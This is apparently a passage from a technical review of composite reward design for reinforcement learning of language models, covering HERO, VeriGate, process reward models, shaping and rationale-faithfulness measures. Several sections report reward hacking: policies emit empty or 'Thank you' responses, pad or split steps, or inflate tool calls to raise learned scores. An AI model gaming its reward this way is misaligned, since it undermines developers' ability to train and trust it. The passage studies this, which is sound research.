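| 1 below | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| 0.2 below | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Equal | 1.25 | 1.70 |
| 0.2 above | 1.60 | 2.40 |
| 1 above | 1.99 | 2.99 |

The largest possible weight is 4 times the smallest in the main text and 7.5 times in the appendix. Either way, a one-point difference in σ moves the weight almost to its limit. AceMath-7B-RM's scores span several points, so the weight may switch between its limits more than it adjusts gradually.

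The weight partly restores information that the rescaling discards. If four wrong rollouts have nearly equal scores, the rescaling still spreads them across the whole band, but the low σ then reduces the weight. However, σ measures the spread of the scores, not the difficulty of the prompt. A prompt with both clearly right and clearly wrong solutions tends to have a high σ, while a very hard prompt on which every rollout fails in the same way has a low one.

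### Results on two base models

Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base and the weaker OctoThinker-8B-Hybrid-Base on problems from OpenMathReasoning, a large mathematics dataset. They first fine-tuned each model on 2,000 of its own correct solutions, because training directly from the base models was unstable. They then ran GRPO on 2,000 easily checked problems, 2,000 hard-to-check ones, or 1,000 of each. They set the ranges α and β to 0.05 for the easily checked set and 0.1 for the other two.

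The easy tests are MATH500, AMC, Minerva and Olympiad, which a rule-based checker can grade. The hard tests are HardVerify-Math and about 750 questions from TextBookReasoning, which a GPT-4-series model graded against reference answers. Each cell of the table gives the average on the easy tests, then the average on the hard ones.

| Base model | Training problems | Reward model alone | Answer check alone | HERO |
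|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Easily checked | 56.4 / 54.6 | 58.3 / 57.1 | 62.0 / 66.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | Hard to check | 55.1 / 53.7 | 47.4 / 54.2 | 56.8 / 56.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | Mixed | 55.1 / 54.0 | 56.1 / 58.9 | 58.8 / 64.1 |
| OctoThinker-8B | Easily checked | 38.1 / 28.7 | 37.6 / 30.3 | 40.1 / 32.6 |
| OctoThinker-8B | Hard to check | 35.4 / 30.9 | 34.6 / 27.8 | 41.0 / 34.6 |
| OctoThinker-8B | Mixed | 35.6 / 30.1 | 35.4 / 28.2 | 40.2 / 33.2 |

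Before reinforcement learning, fine-tuned Qwen averaged 48.2 and 47.1, and fine-tuned OctoThinker averaged 33.3 and 27.0. HERO had the highest average in all twelve comparisons, beating the better single signal by 1.7 to 9.2 points. The paper reports no repeated training runs, so this consistency is stronger evidence than any one result.

The published training curves show some of the noise. The check-only run and the HERO run started from the same fine-tuned Qwen model, but their MATH500 accuracies at step 0 were 69.2% and 72.8%, respectively. The gap was larger later in training. HERO passed 80% by step 30 and ended at 84.2%, while the check-only run took all 300 steps to reach 80.2%.

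The largest gain was on HardVerify-Math, where HERO raised Qwen's score from 61.0 to 73.2 after training on easily checked problems. With 250 problems and one answer to each, the standard error of the difference is about 4 points, so sampling of the test questions alone is unlikely to explain this gain. But in the same setting, OctoThinker scored lower on HardVerify-Math with HERO (28.4) than with the answer check (31.6). Its hard-test average was still higher with HERO, entirely because of TextBookReasoning.

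A better answer check can provide part of the gain. Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with a general language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, as the checker. When trained on the mixed problems, the model averaged 58.0 on the easy tests and 63.3 on the hard ones, 0.8 points below HERO on each. When trained on easily checked problems, it trailed HERO by 3.9 and 3.8 points.

The "hard-to-check" training set probably contains many problems that are simply harder to solve. The experimenters generated solutions to 40,000 problems, ran the answers through a rule-based check, and put the problems that passed in the easily checked set and the rest in the hard-to-check set. An answer can fail the check because it is wrong or because the check rejects the form of a correct answer.

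One row of the results also looks like a copying error, because the reward model's scores on the four easy tests are identical to the decimal for the hard-to-check and mixed training sets. The experimenters name verl's version of math_verify as the baseline check, but the appendix mentions the separate math_verify library, which had much lower recall in their comparison of checkers.

The training sets are small, and all the problems are mathematical. Tao and colleagues suggest that code tests or other structured checks could replace the mathematical rules, but they did not test this.

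### Which parts of HERO matter

All the ablations used Qwen3-4B-Base and, except where noted below, the easily checked training set. As in the comparison with plain sums, the last column matches HardVerify-Math alone.

| Version | Easy tests | HardVerify-Math |
|---|---|---|
| Full HERO, α = β = 0.05 | 62.0 | 73.2 |
| Band for wrong answers only | 61.4 | 68.4 |
| Band for right answers only | 60.3 | 65.2 |
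| No bands | 59.4 | 62.2 |
| Range widened to 0.1 | 60.3 | 69.8 |
| Range widened to 0.2 | 59.4 | 68.6 |
| No prompt weight | 60.8 | 69.4 |
| 72B reward model instead of 7B | 62.8 | 71.4 |

Ordering the wrong answers helped more than ordering the right ones. Tao and colleagues attribute this to the variety of reasoning errors in the wrong answers. Another possible cause is that the check rejects some correct answers, which the reward model can then rank above truly wrong ones. This probably matters less here, because at least one answer to each of these training problems had already passed the check.

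Widening the bands lowered scores on the easily checked problems. At a range of 0.2, the easy-test average was no better than with no bands. With the mixed training set, a range of 0.1 worked best, scoring 58.8 on the easy tests and 71.4 on HardVerify-Math. A range of 0.05 scored 56.4 and 68.8, and 0.2 scored 58.1 and 69.6. The best range depends on the data, so a developer would have to tune it.

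Using a reward model ten times larger made little difference. Scores rose by 0.8 points on the easy tests and fell by 1.8 on HardVerify-Math. The scorer's quality may still matter, because Tao and colleagues did not measure whether the larger model ranked these rollouts any better.

### How standardisation undoes the limits

Whether narrow bands limit the learned score's influence depends on how the training algorithm computes advantages. In a saturated group, all the rewards lie in one band. Ordinary GRPO divides by their standard deviation, which cancels the effect of the band's width, just as it cancels λ2 in a weighted sum.

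Suppose all four rollouts are wrong and have scores of 5, 3, 1 and −1. With α = 0.05, their rewards are 0.050, 0.017, −0.017 and −0.050. Dividing these by their standard deviation gives advantages of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, the same as the reward model's scores would give without bands. The table compares this group with the mixed group from the earlier example.

| Group | Range | Prompt weight | Largest advantage, GRPO | Largest advantage, Dr. GRPO |
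|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two right, two wrong | 0.05 | 1 | 1.09 | 0.55 |
| Two right, two wrong | 0.2 | 1 | 1.30 | 0.70 |
| All wrong | 0.05 | 1 | 1.34 | 0.05 |
| All wrong | 0.2 | 1 | 1.34 | 0.20 |
| All wrong | 0.05 | 2 | 1.34 | 0.10 |

Under Dr. GRPO, the narrow band works as intended, and the largest advantage in the all-wrong group is about a tenth of that in the mixed group. Under ordinary GRPO, the learned score has a small effect in mixed groups but alone determines the advantages in saturated ones. Tao and colleagues explain that wider bands suit data with many saturated groups because they add variation there. That explanation holds only without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which cancels the effect of band width in those groups.

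Multiplying all the rewards in any group by the prompt weight w leaves the advantages unchanged, because dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels w. Doubling both weights in a weighted sum has no effect for the same reason. The prompt weight changes the update only if the algorithm omits this division or applies the weight after it.

It is unclear which of these Tao and colleagues did. They call the step "advantage reweighting", but their formula multiplies the reward, and the paper includes no formula for the advantage or link to code. They ran GRPO in verl. According to verl's documentation page *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)*, developers turn off the division with the setting `norm_adv_by_std_in_grpo`. HERO's hyperparameter tables do not list this setting, which suggests the division was on.

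If the prompt weight cancelled, its ablation compared two runs with the same advantages, and the differences of 1.2 points on the easy tests and 3.8 on HardVerify-Math would be variation between runs. The version with no bands is a similar comparison, because its reward is presumably the answer check multiplied by the prompt weight. It scored 59.4 and 62.2, against 58.3 and 61.0 for the check-only run in the main results. If the weight did cancel, differences of one to four points can arise by chance, and several of the ablation results are no larger than that.

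A developer who wants both components to work as described could omit the division and keep HERO's formula. Another option is to standardise first and then multiply the advantages by w, but the learned score would still have a large effect in saturated groups. With the main text's constants, the largest advantage in the all-wrong example would be about 0.67 even at the lowest weight.

The rescaling and the division both enlarge small differences, so noise in the learned score matters more than one would expect from the narrow range. *Prioritizing the Best* measured this noise for a language-model judge by repeating the scoring four times on 500 prompts with eight rollouts each. The average variance of the rewards was 0.026 when the judge scored each response separately and 0.016 when it ranked all the correct responses to a prompt together. Joint ranking gives the judge a common standard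 for the responses it compares, but a more consistent ranking can still be wrong.

Allowing ties is another way to keep trivial differences out of the update. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses bands with an amplitude of 0.15 for software-engineering agents, and a judge compares pairs of attempts with the same test result. In preliminary experiments, the judge instead rated all attempts with the same test result together from 1 to 5, with ties allowed. This needs fewer calls to the judge but produced no clear improvement, and neither did grading against a list of criteria.

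### When every answer is wrong

Bands and gates differ most on prompts that the policy never solves, where a band rewards the wrong rollouts with the highest learned scores. *CoRPO* (2025) argues that failed attempts should never get a positive advantage, though they often do in GRPO early in training and on difficult tasks.

Narrow bands keep wrong rollouts from getting positive advantages when any answer is right, at least in small groups. With eight rollouts and α = β = 0.05, a single right answer keeps every wrong rollout's reward below the group mean. With wider bands, some wrong rollouts can score above the mean. At α = β = 0.2, a lone right answer gets a reward of 0.8. If the seven wrong rollouts' rewards are evenly spread across their band, the group mean is 0.1, and the top two wrong rollouts, at 0.20 and 0.13, get positive advantages.

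When a group has no correct rollout, some wrong rollouts get a positive advantage whatever the range, unless all their scores are equal. This can help if the check rejects "180 minutes" because the reference is "3 hours", since a good reward model may rank that response first, and training then moves the policy towards it. A rollout with sound steps and a late slip may also deserve more reward than one whose approach was wrong from the start. But HERO relies on s most heavily in these groups, where m cannot correct it. If the highest-scoring rollout contains a convincing false premise, training reinforces that premise, and the group has no correct rollout for m to reward instead.

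The hard-to-check training set is the best available test of this reliance, because Tao and colleagues report that the check rarely accepted an answer there and many groups were all wrong. In such groups, HERO with ordinary GRPO would be equivalent to training on the reward model alone. The Qwen results fit this account. After training on the hard-to-check set, HERO led the reward model by 1.7 points on the easy tests and 2.8 on the hard ones, compared with 5.6 and 11.7 after training on easily checked problems. The OctoThinker results do not fit it, because HERO's lead on the easy tests was larger after training on the hard-to-check set (5.6 points) than after training on easily checked problems (2.0).

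HERO's final scores don't show whether it would stay stable with longer training on hard-to-check problems. Training with the reward model alone collapsed on the hard-to-check set within 150 steps. Tao and colleagues published HERO's training curves only for the easily checked set, where training with the reward model alone was also stable.

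## Scoring individual steps and changing the weight during training

When a response has a single reward, GRPO gives every step the same advantage. If a ten-step solution fails because of an error in step eight, the update discourages all ten steps. The same happens with the Generative Adversarial Reasoner and R-AIRL, which average their scores into one number per response. If each step has its own advantage, training can reinforce the first seven steps and discourage the eighth.

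When steps are scored individually, the policy may be able to increase its reward by adding, splitting or merging steps without reasoning any better, because its output determines how many steps there are to score.

### Summing and averaging step scores

Suppose a process reward model scores each step between 0 and 1. One response solves a problem in three sound steps. Another takes four steps, one of them wrong. A third makes the same mistake but adds six trivial steps, such as restating the question.

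| Response | Step scores | Sum | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 2.7 | 0.90 | 0.9 |
| Flawed | 0.9, 0.9, 0.3, 0.9 | 3.0 | 0.75 | 0.3 |
| Flawed and padded | The same, plus six scores of 1.0 | 9.0 | 0.90 | 0.3 |

Summing the step scores gives the flawed response a higher reward than the sound one because it has an extra step, and padding triples that reward. Averaging ranks the two unpadded responses correctly, but padding still raises the flawed response's average to that of the sound one. Padding does not change the minimum step score.

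By default, reinforcement learning values an action by the total reward from that point on. If three steps score 0.9, 0.3 and 0.9, their totals are 2.1, 1.2 and 0.9, so the wrong second step gets more credit than the sound third step. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) instead gives the lowest score to every step up to and including the worst one, and gives later steps 0 because they no longer affect the minimum. The three steps then get 0.3, 0.3 and 0.

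They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with both rules. With sums, training collapsed at step 25, even when they added an answer check. By step 80, average accuracy on five benchmarks was about 30%, below the untrained model's 39.5%. Summing had rewarded steps that planned a solution more than steps that carried it out, so the policy learned to plan without solving anything.

With minimums, training on step scores alone reached an average accuracy of 49.3%, compared with 48.3% for the answer check alone. Using step scores on every problem and the answer check on a tenth of them reached 53.3%. Most of the combination's gain over the answer check alone came from AMC23, which has only 40 problems. The combination scored 82.5% there and the answer check 60.0%. On the other four benchmarks, the combination averaged 46.0% and the answer check 45.3%. The combination also beat the answer check by 3.8 and 2.7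 points on two other base models, and those gains did not depend on AMC23.

These figures come from each run's best checkpoint. With step scores alone, the policy began to hack the reward at training step 270, writing empty responses or phrases such as "Thank you." The scorer rates each part of a response using only the text up to that point, so it gave the phrase a high score even though no solution followed. The answer check prevented this, but training still collapsed at step 365 when Cheng and colleagues doubled the step scores in a combined run on another model. Shortly before the collapse, long, repetitive responses had begun to pass the answer check.

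Averaging has also failed in practice. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, trained a policy with a reward model that judges each step and then the whole solution. One of their rewards was 0.4 times the share of steps judged correct plus 0.6 times the verdict on the whole solution. The policy split simple operations into many small steps to raise the share. Of the four rewards they tried, this one gave the lowest accuracy. Another design divided each step's score by the number of steps. The policy then put the whole solution into one step, which earned 1, whereas each step in a five-step solution would earn 0.2.

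These rewards used the model's verdict instead of an answer check, so they show how policies exploit step scores but do not test a composite reward that includes m. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) cites other studies in which policies added unnecessary steps or wrote very few steps, and their accuracy did not improve.

### Moving credit within a response

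Another approach uses the outcome to decide whether a response deserves credit and uses step scores only to divide that credit. The best of the four designs that Rahman and colleagues tested works this way. It applies a positive advantage only to the steps judged correct and a negative advantage only to those judged incorrect. This design reached 44.0% on three benchmarks, compared with 41.1% when every step received the same advantage. Two of the benchmarks have only 30 problems each, so about three problems could account for a gap of this size. The design also needed a penalty on extra steps, because without one the policy inflated the step count again.

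Zhang and colleagues rescale the advantage instead of removing it. Their search agent, LeTS, uses

Aᵢⱼ = (1 + sign(Aᵢ)·λ·zᵢⱼ)·Aᵢ

where Aᵢ is the advantage of response i from its outcome reward and zᵢⱼ is the score of step j, standardised within that response. With λ = 0.2, a step one standard deviation above the response's average gets +1.2 when Aᵢ is +1 and −0.8 when Aᵢ is −1. Good steps therefore get more credit in a successful response and less blame in a failed one. The standardised scores average zero, so extra steps cannot raise the response's average advantage.

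LeTS uses rules to score steps. In a correct response, a search scores lower if it retrieves documents the agent already has. In a weaker response, a search scores higher if it retrieves the same documents as a correct response. Across three models, agents trained this way had average exact-match accuracy on four benchmarks 1.1 to 2.6 points higher than agents trained only on outcomes. The clearer benefit is that they also made 31% fewer searches.

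A policy can still manipulate step credit when the total is fixed. *DRACO* (2026) divides a response's advantage so that a step's total credit does not depend on its length in tokens, but splitting a step still changes the shares. If two steps have weights of 0.8 and 0.2, splitting the first into two steps of 0.8 each raises their combined share from 80% to 89%. DRACO avoids this problem because its steps have natural boundaries, which written reasoning lacks. Each step is one block of code that the agent submits, and the policy cannot redraw the boundaries within a block.

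In a saturated group, these methods have no credit to divide, because every outcome advantage is zero.

### Which extra rewards leave the best policy unchanged

A result from before language models explains why raw step scores are risky. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, asked which extra rewards can guide learning without changing the best policy. Their answer uses a potential, Φ, which assigns a number to each state. For a language model, the state is the prompt and the text so far. Moving from state s to state s′ adds

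F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, usually 1 for language models. The best policy stays the same for any choice of Φ. They also proved that any other added reward can make a worse policy look best, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

When γ is 1, the differences in potential between steps sum to the final potential minus the starting one. Every response begins with the same prompt, so if the final potential is always zero, the differences add the same total, −Φ(start), to every response's reward and do not change the ranking.

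Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrates the risk with a bicycle that must reach a goal worth 100 points. Each move loses 1 point, and the designer adds 3 for each move towards the goal. A move forward therefore earns 2 points and a move back loses 1, so the bicycle gains 1 point per round trip and can earn more by repeating it forever than by reaching the goal. If the bonus instead comes from a potential that rises by 3 with each step towards the goal, moving back loses those 3 points and the round trip loses 2 overall, as it did without the bonus. In a 1998 experiment, a simulated bicycle that received a bonus for driving towards the goal and no penalty for driving away did go in circles.

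Raw step scores work like the bonus of 3 because a trivial step earns a positive score that is never subtracted. Suppose a process reward model estimates the chance of success as 0.3 at the start, 0.5 after one step, 0.5 after a restatement of that step, and 0.9 after the last step. Adding the raw step scores gives 1.9 with the restatement and 1.4 without it. Adding the changes from one score to the next gives 0.6 either way. *SHAPE* (2026) applies this idea to mathematical reasoning and uses a discount based on segment length to discourage wordy segments.

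However, the theorem requires a final change from 0.9 to zero, which gives every response a total of −0.3. GRPO with one advantage per response subtracts this shared amount, so strict potential-based shaping has no effect there. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) omits the final change, so its shaping reward reduces to the learned score of the finished response. This is an ordinary composite reward, and it can change which response ranks first.

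A designer may want the extra reward to change the ranking, because otherwise it cannot favour the better-reasoned of two right answers. *Tev* (2026), which trains agents on long tasks, deliberately gives up the full guarantee that the ranking stays the same. Its progress score distinguishes between failed attempts, but any attempt that passes the final check still scores higher than any that fails, as with separate reward bands.

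### How VeriGate uses step scores

*VeriGate* uses step scores only where the answer check gives no update. For each prompt, the policy samples eight responses, and the check decides what happens next:

- If some answers are right and some are wrong, training uses ordinary GRPO and ignores the step scores.
- If all the answers are wrong, the step scores determine the update.
- If all the answers are right, there is no update from either signal.

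The method therefore never gives a higher reward to a sound derivation than to a lucky one when both reach the right answer. It is meant to help the policy learn from problems it cannot yet solve.

When every response in a group is wrong, a process reward model scores each step, with steps separated by blank lines. Each step receives the sum of its own score and all later scores in that response. The method standardises these sums across all steps in the group, and each token gets its step's standardised sum as its advantage.

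If a step's reward is the sum of future step scores, a model can increase it by adding unnecessary steps. For example, if two wrong responses each have three steps scored 0.5, and one adds three more steps with the same score, the longer response gets a larger sum.

| Response | Future sums | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Either response, before padding | 1.5, 1.0, 0.5 | +1.22, 0, −1.22 |
| Padded response | 3.0, 2.5, 2.0, 1.5, 1.0, 0.5 | +1.84, +1.22, +0.61, 0, −0.61, −1.22 |
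| Unpadded response, after the other's padding | 1.5, 1.0, 0.5 | 0, −0.61, −1.22 |

Training now favours the first three steps of the longer response, although every step has the same score. Even without padding, early steps get more credit than late ones because more scores follow them.

*VeriGate* proves that its advantages stay the same if all the future sums for a prompt shift or scale together, so the model can't gain from a style that raises every response's scores equally. The proof doesn't cover padding, which raises one response's sums relative to the others. Ordinary GRPO has the same protection against uniform changes to the responses' rewards.

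The researchers trained small Qwen models on mathematics problems. The table shows the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on six benchmarks, calculated from the published scores.

| Reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answer check, GRPO | 24.8% |
| Answer check, Dr. GRPO | 26.6% |
| One process score per response, every prompt | 10.0% |
| One process score per response, all-wrong groups only | 26.7% |
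| Step advantages, every prompt | 21.7% |
| Step advantages without future sums, all-wrong groups only | 25.3% |
| Full VeriGate | 27.8% |

VeriGate's gate, which applies the process score only to groups where every response is wrong, improved accuracy more than step-level credit did. Adding the gate raised accuracy by 16.7 points when each response had one score, and by 6.1 points when each step had its own advantage. With the gate in place, step-level advantages added only 1.1 points over a single score per response.

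The headline gains of about 20% and 12% are averages of relative improvements. VeriGate beat GRPO by 3.0 percentage points on the smaller model and by 1.6 on a 7-billion-parameter model. About two-thirds of the smaller model's gain came from one benchmark, AMC. Dr. GRPO, which needs no process reward model, did better than VeriGate on MATH-500 (44.4% against 41.6%) and on AIME.

Another test scored responses with Math-Shepherd, a second process reward model that was not used in training. The policy trained on one process score per response averaged 0.51 on the training scorer and 0.03 on Math-Shepherd, while VeriGate's policy averaged 0.20 and 0.14. The first policy had apparently learned to produce responses that one particular scorer rates highly, while VeriGate's gains carried over better. Accuracy was under 2% for both policies, so the comparison is about how the two reward models score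 wrong solutions.

The gate also relies on the process reward model where that model's scores are least reliable. The scores matched correctness reasonably well on MATH-500 but poorly on the harder DAPO-MATH set, where the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter policy failed every attempt on 82.9% of prompts. That share was still 78.2% after one epoch of ordinary GRPO, so the process reward model would determine most updates on such data.

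*VeriGate* also tests a simpler composite that adds λ·m to every step's score on every prompt. Larger values of λ brought no consistent improvement, and accuracy sometimes fell. If the method then summed these scores as usual, correct answers with more steps would have earned higher totals, which may have contributed to the poor results.

### A fixed and a decaying weight in video editing

In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026) tested changing the process weight during training. They trained Qwen3.5-9B to edit film trailers with software tools. The four types of task were choosing shots, ordering them, trimming them, and adding sound and transitions (called Fine Cut). The untrained model took 87 turns on average for Fine Cut and 15 to 22 for the other tasks, where a turn is one request to the model and may include several tool calls.

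The outcome reward rates the finished edit from 0 to 1. A second model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, rates each turn as −1, 0 or +1, and the method averages three ratings. The two signals combine as advantages:

Aᵢₜ = outcome advantage of rollout i + λ·(process advantage of turn t)

The process advantage compares each turn with the same-numbered turns in other rollouts. One run used no process reward, a second kept the process weight λ at 0.5 for all 50 updates, and a third lowered λ to zero between updates 20 and 30. The decay followed a cubic curve, so λ had already fallen to 0.06 by update 25.

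| Training | Average on the three shorter task types | Fine Cut | Turns | Rollouts truncated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.388 | 0.152 | 41.7 | 1.5% |
| Outcome reward only | 0.559 | 0.201 | 45.1 | 0.3% |
| λ fixed at 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.239 | 82.4 | 44.1% |
| λ decayed to 0 | 0.568 | 0.293 | 56.9 | 6.2% |

With the fixed weight, the process reward kept rising after update 30 while the outcome reward fell. The agent made three times as many tool calls as the outcome-only agent, and 44.1% of its rollouts hit a limit on turns or text before it finished. The judge gave +1 for useful new evidence and 0 for routine file operations, so inspecting more footage probably earned more reward than submitting the result. Comparing turns at the same position in each rollout keeps the agent from gaining reward simply by adding turns, but it did not stop this behaviour.

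Decaying the weight restored performance on the three shorter task types to about the level of outcome-only training (0.568 against 0.559) and raised Fine Cut from 0.201 to 0.293. Zhao and colleagues suggest that Fine Cut benefits because its rollouts mix good and bad turns, which a single advantage for the whole rollout cannot separate. In the untrained model's attempts, the judge rated 17% of Fine Cut turns as good and 36% as bad, while good turns far outnumbered bad ones in the other tasks.

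The evidence for the schedule is limited. Each method had one training seed, and the four repeated evaluations measure only variation in the finished model's attempts. The experimenters chose the decay interval after seeing when the fixed-weight run went wrong. They did not report a run with a small constant weight, which might have worked equally well. Fine Cut also has no rule-based score. Its outcome judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, comes from the same family as the process judge, so some of the gain may reflect preferences the two judges share.

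For text reasoning, the most relevant finding is that a policy rewarded for useful-looking work can keep doing it until it has no room left to answer. Written solutions have length limits too, and in the *PAPO* experiment, responses also grew much longer before accuracy collapsed. The size of the effects in the agent study is less likely to carry over. Its outcome reward gave partial credit where an exact-match check would give 0 or 1. Its process judge received the agent's actions and tool results but not its private reasoning, so the study did not test a score for rationales.

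### When to give the learned score its weight

Sahoo (2025), in *The Good, The Bad, and The Hybrid*, tested schedules on written mathematics. One schedule starts with a continuous reward and shifts to a "hard" one, which combines the answer check with a small format bonus:

R(t) = w(t)·R_hard + (1 − w(t))·R_continuous

The weight w is 0 until step 50, rises steadily to 1 at step 150 and stays there until training ends at step 200. A second schedule runs in the opposite direction. The continuous reward includes partial credit for numerically close answers, the probability of the text under a language model, and agreement between the reasoning and the answer. It also includes a reasoning-quality term that measures length, step words and mathematical symbols. No trained model is used to check whether the steps are sound, and a policy can get a higher reward by writing "first" and "second" without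 improving its logic.

On 100 school-level problems, the hard reward alone reached 40% accuracy, the continuous reward 28%, and each schedule 33%. According to the abstract, hybrids converge faster and are more stable, but the hard reward was the most accurate. Sahoo measures stability only by how little the reward varies, and by that measure the continuous-to-hard schedule was the least stable. With 100 problems and one seed, the seven-point gap between the hard reward and the schedules could be due to chance. The experiment doesn't support scheduling, but it also provides little evidence about scheduling with a well-trained scorer.

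How a weight schedule is applied in GRPO may matter as much as its timing. Sahoo adds the rewards before standardising them, whereas Zhao and colleagues standardise first and then multiply the process advantage by λ. In a group of four wrong answers with learned scores of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, the two methods give different results as the weight falls.

| Weight of the learned score | Largest advantage, weight applied before standardising | Largest advantage, weight applied after |
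|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.34 | 0.67 |
| 0.0625 | 1.34 | 0.08 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

Applying the weight before standardising makes it cancel in saturated groups, as λ2 does in a fixed sum. A gradual decay then has no effect in those groups until the weight reaches zero, when the weighted score suddenly stops contributing. Applying the weight to the advantage instead keeps the change gradual.

The case for using the learned score early is that the answer check produces few updates while the policy fails most problems. The scorer may also be more reliable then, because the policy hasn't yet learned to exploit it. Ending with the answer check alone can correct bad behavior that the learned score rewarded, though only on prompts where some answers are right and some are wrong. A constant weight keeps rewarding that behavior for the rest of the run. DeepSeek added preference rewards late in R1's training,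 which also limited the time for reward hacking but left no later phase without those rewards to correct it.

VeriGate uses a different kind of schedule, in which the learned score stops affecting a prompt once the policy begins to solve it. This avoids choosing when to remove the score, but the score keeps affecting prompts that the policy always fails. A fixed cutoff removes it from all prompts, including those where the answer check still provides no update.

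Neither approach directly maintains the quality of reasoning once the learned score is gone. Some effects of early guidance did last in the video-editing experiment. After 20 updates without the process reward, the agent still wrote 1,035 characters of reasoning per turn, compared with 618 for the outcome-only agent, and used phrases that signal self-correction almost twice as often. These measures do not show whether the reasoning or the corrections were valid.

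## Effects on the quality of rationales

Researchers test the different parts of rationale quality separately, because a rationale can pass one test and fail another.

### Measuring a rationale

One test of a rationale is whether another model can recover the answer from it. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) measures this with a score called sufficiency of reasoning (SR). A program deletes the answer from the rationale, and a reader model, GPT-4o mini, then predicts the answer twice, once from the rationale alone and once from the rationale with the question. SR is 1 if the two predictions match and 0 if they differ. A vague rationale such as "apply each operation in order" scores 0 because the reader model needs the question to predict the answer.

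The test is lenient. It compares the reader's two predictions with each other, so a rationale can score 1 even if its argument is wrong. Copying the question into the rationale also raises the score, so a stricter version, SR−, deletes paraphrases of the question as well.

A second test asks whether the rationale affects the policy's own answer. The causal importance of reasoning (CIR) cuts the rationale off after each token k, forces an immediate answer, and records the probability pₖ of the answer the policy finally gave. With the whole rationale of T tokens, that probability is p_T. Then

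CIR = average over k of JS(pₖ, p_T)

where JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probabilities are. Suppose the policy finally answers 1/4 with probability 0.9. A cut at which it would have given that answer with probability 0.1 contributes 0.53 (in bits). If it would already have given it with probability 0.85, the cut contributes only 0.004. A CIR near zero therefore means that the policy had settled on its answer before writing the rationale.

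The formula also penalises rationales that check their answers. If a rationale reaches the answer halfway through and the rest is verification, the later cuts contribute almost nothing.

Other researchers insert a hint into the prompt, such as a remark that a professor favours a certain answer. When the hint changes the policy's answer, they check whether the rationale mentions the hint.

None of these tests shows that the steps are valid. In the fraction example, a reader could easily get 1/4 from rollout B's instruction to strike out both 6s, and the policy may have used that step, but the step is invalid. To find the fault, a grader has to assess the argument itself. In blinded grading, the grader does not know which training method produced the text and so cannot favour one.

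### What answer-only training leaves unimproved

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues trained the small model Qwen2.5-3B with a rule-based score for the final answer on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of automatically graded puzzles. During training, CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR on 17. On 18 tasks, the final CIR was below 0.1.

Accuracy could improve while the rationales got worse. On a task that required rotating and cropping matrices, the policy learned to answer more questions correctly, but its rationales shrank to general plans that left out the intermediate matrices. On a geometry task, where the policy calculated slopes and intersections, both accuracy and rationale quality improved.

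The experimenters then trained the model to answer the same tasks without reasoning. On tasks where CIR and SR both ended below 0.15, the reasoning policy was on average 5.3 percentage points less accurate than the one that answered directly. On the remaining tasks, it was 18 points more accurate. This suggests that the answer check encourages useful reasoning mainly where the policy needs reasoning to succeed. SR tended to rise with accuracy (correlation 0.57), but CIR showed no clear relation to it (0.17).

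Fine-tuning on a few example rationales helped more than the answer check had. On eight tasks where CIR and SR were near zero, the researchers first fine-tuned the model on rationales from OpenAI's o3-mini, with the answers left out. With 64 examples followed by ordinary reinforcement learning, CIR reached about 0.4 and SR about 0.65. Without the examples, CIR was about 0.05 and SR was under 0.1. The examples also improved final accuracy.

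### Rewarding rationales that another model can follow

SR and CIR can also serve as rewards. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues added one at a time to the answer score, with no gate:

reward = answer score + α·SR, or reward = answer score + β·CIR

Weights of 1.0 worked best of those tried. Rewarding either measure generally raised both, while accuracy stayed about the same as with the answer score alone. SR− also rose, so the policy had not simply learned to repeat the question.

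With α = 1, a wrong answer with a sufficient rationale receives the same total reward as a right answer with an insufficient one. Li and colleagues found that equally weighted sums like this collapse when the second reward is for brevity. SR is probably safer than a brevity reward because a real attempt at the problem usually earns it too. However, on tasks where the model began with almost no correct answers, neither reward reliably improved accuracy.

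A similar reward did conflict with the answer check in *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues, 2026). The paper's method, REMUL, cuts a policy's rationale after 25%, 50% and 75% of its lines. Three listener models receive the question and each partial rationale, continue the reasoning, and give an answer. The policy earns one point for each of the nine answers that matches its own, whether or not that answer is correct.

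The experimenters trained Qwen3-14B in several ways, including with the listener reward alone, the correctness reward alone, and the sum of the two. Each reward rose during training when used alone. With the sum, correctness stopped improving and listener agreement rose more slowly. The table averages the published results over four reasoning benchmarks. The early-answering area is larger when the policy needs more of its rationale to answer correctly. Legibility is another model's rating of how easy the rationale is to follow.

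| Training | Accuracy | Hint mentioned | Early-answering area | Legibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3% | 65.9% | 0.43 | 93.2 |
| Listener reward only | 48.1% | 69.9% | 0.48 | 94.7 |
| Answer check only | 54.0% | 63.6% | 0.39 | 91.1 |
| Sum of both rewards | 49.8% | 63.7% | 0.43 | 93.2 |
| REMUL | 53.0% | 68.4% | 0.46 | 94.1 |

The full method uses the two signals in separate stages. Reinforcement learning uses only the listener reward. Supervised fine-tuning then trains a small set of added parameters to produce correct answers, with a loss computed only on the answer tokens. This recovered most of the accuracy gained from the answer check and kept most of the improvement from the listener reward.

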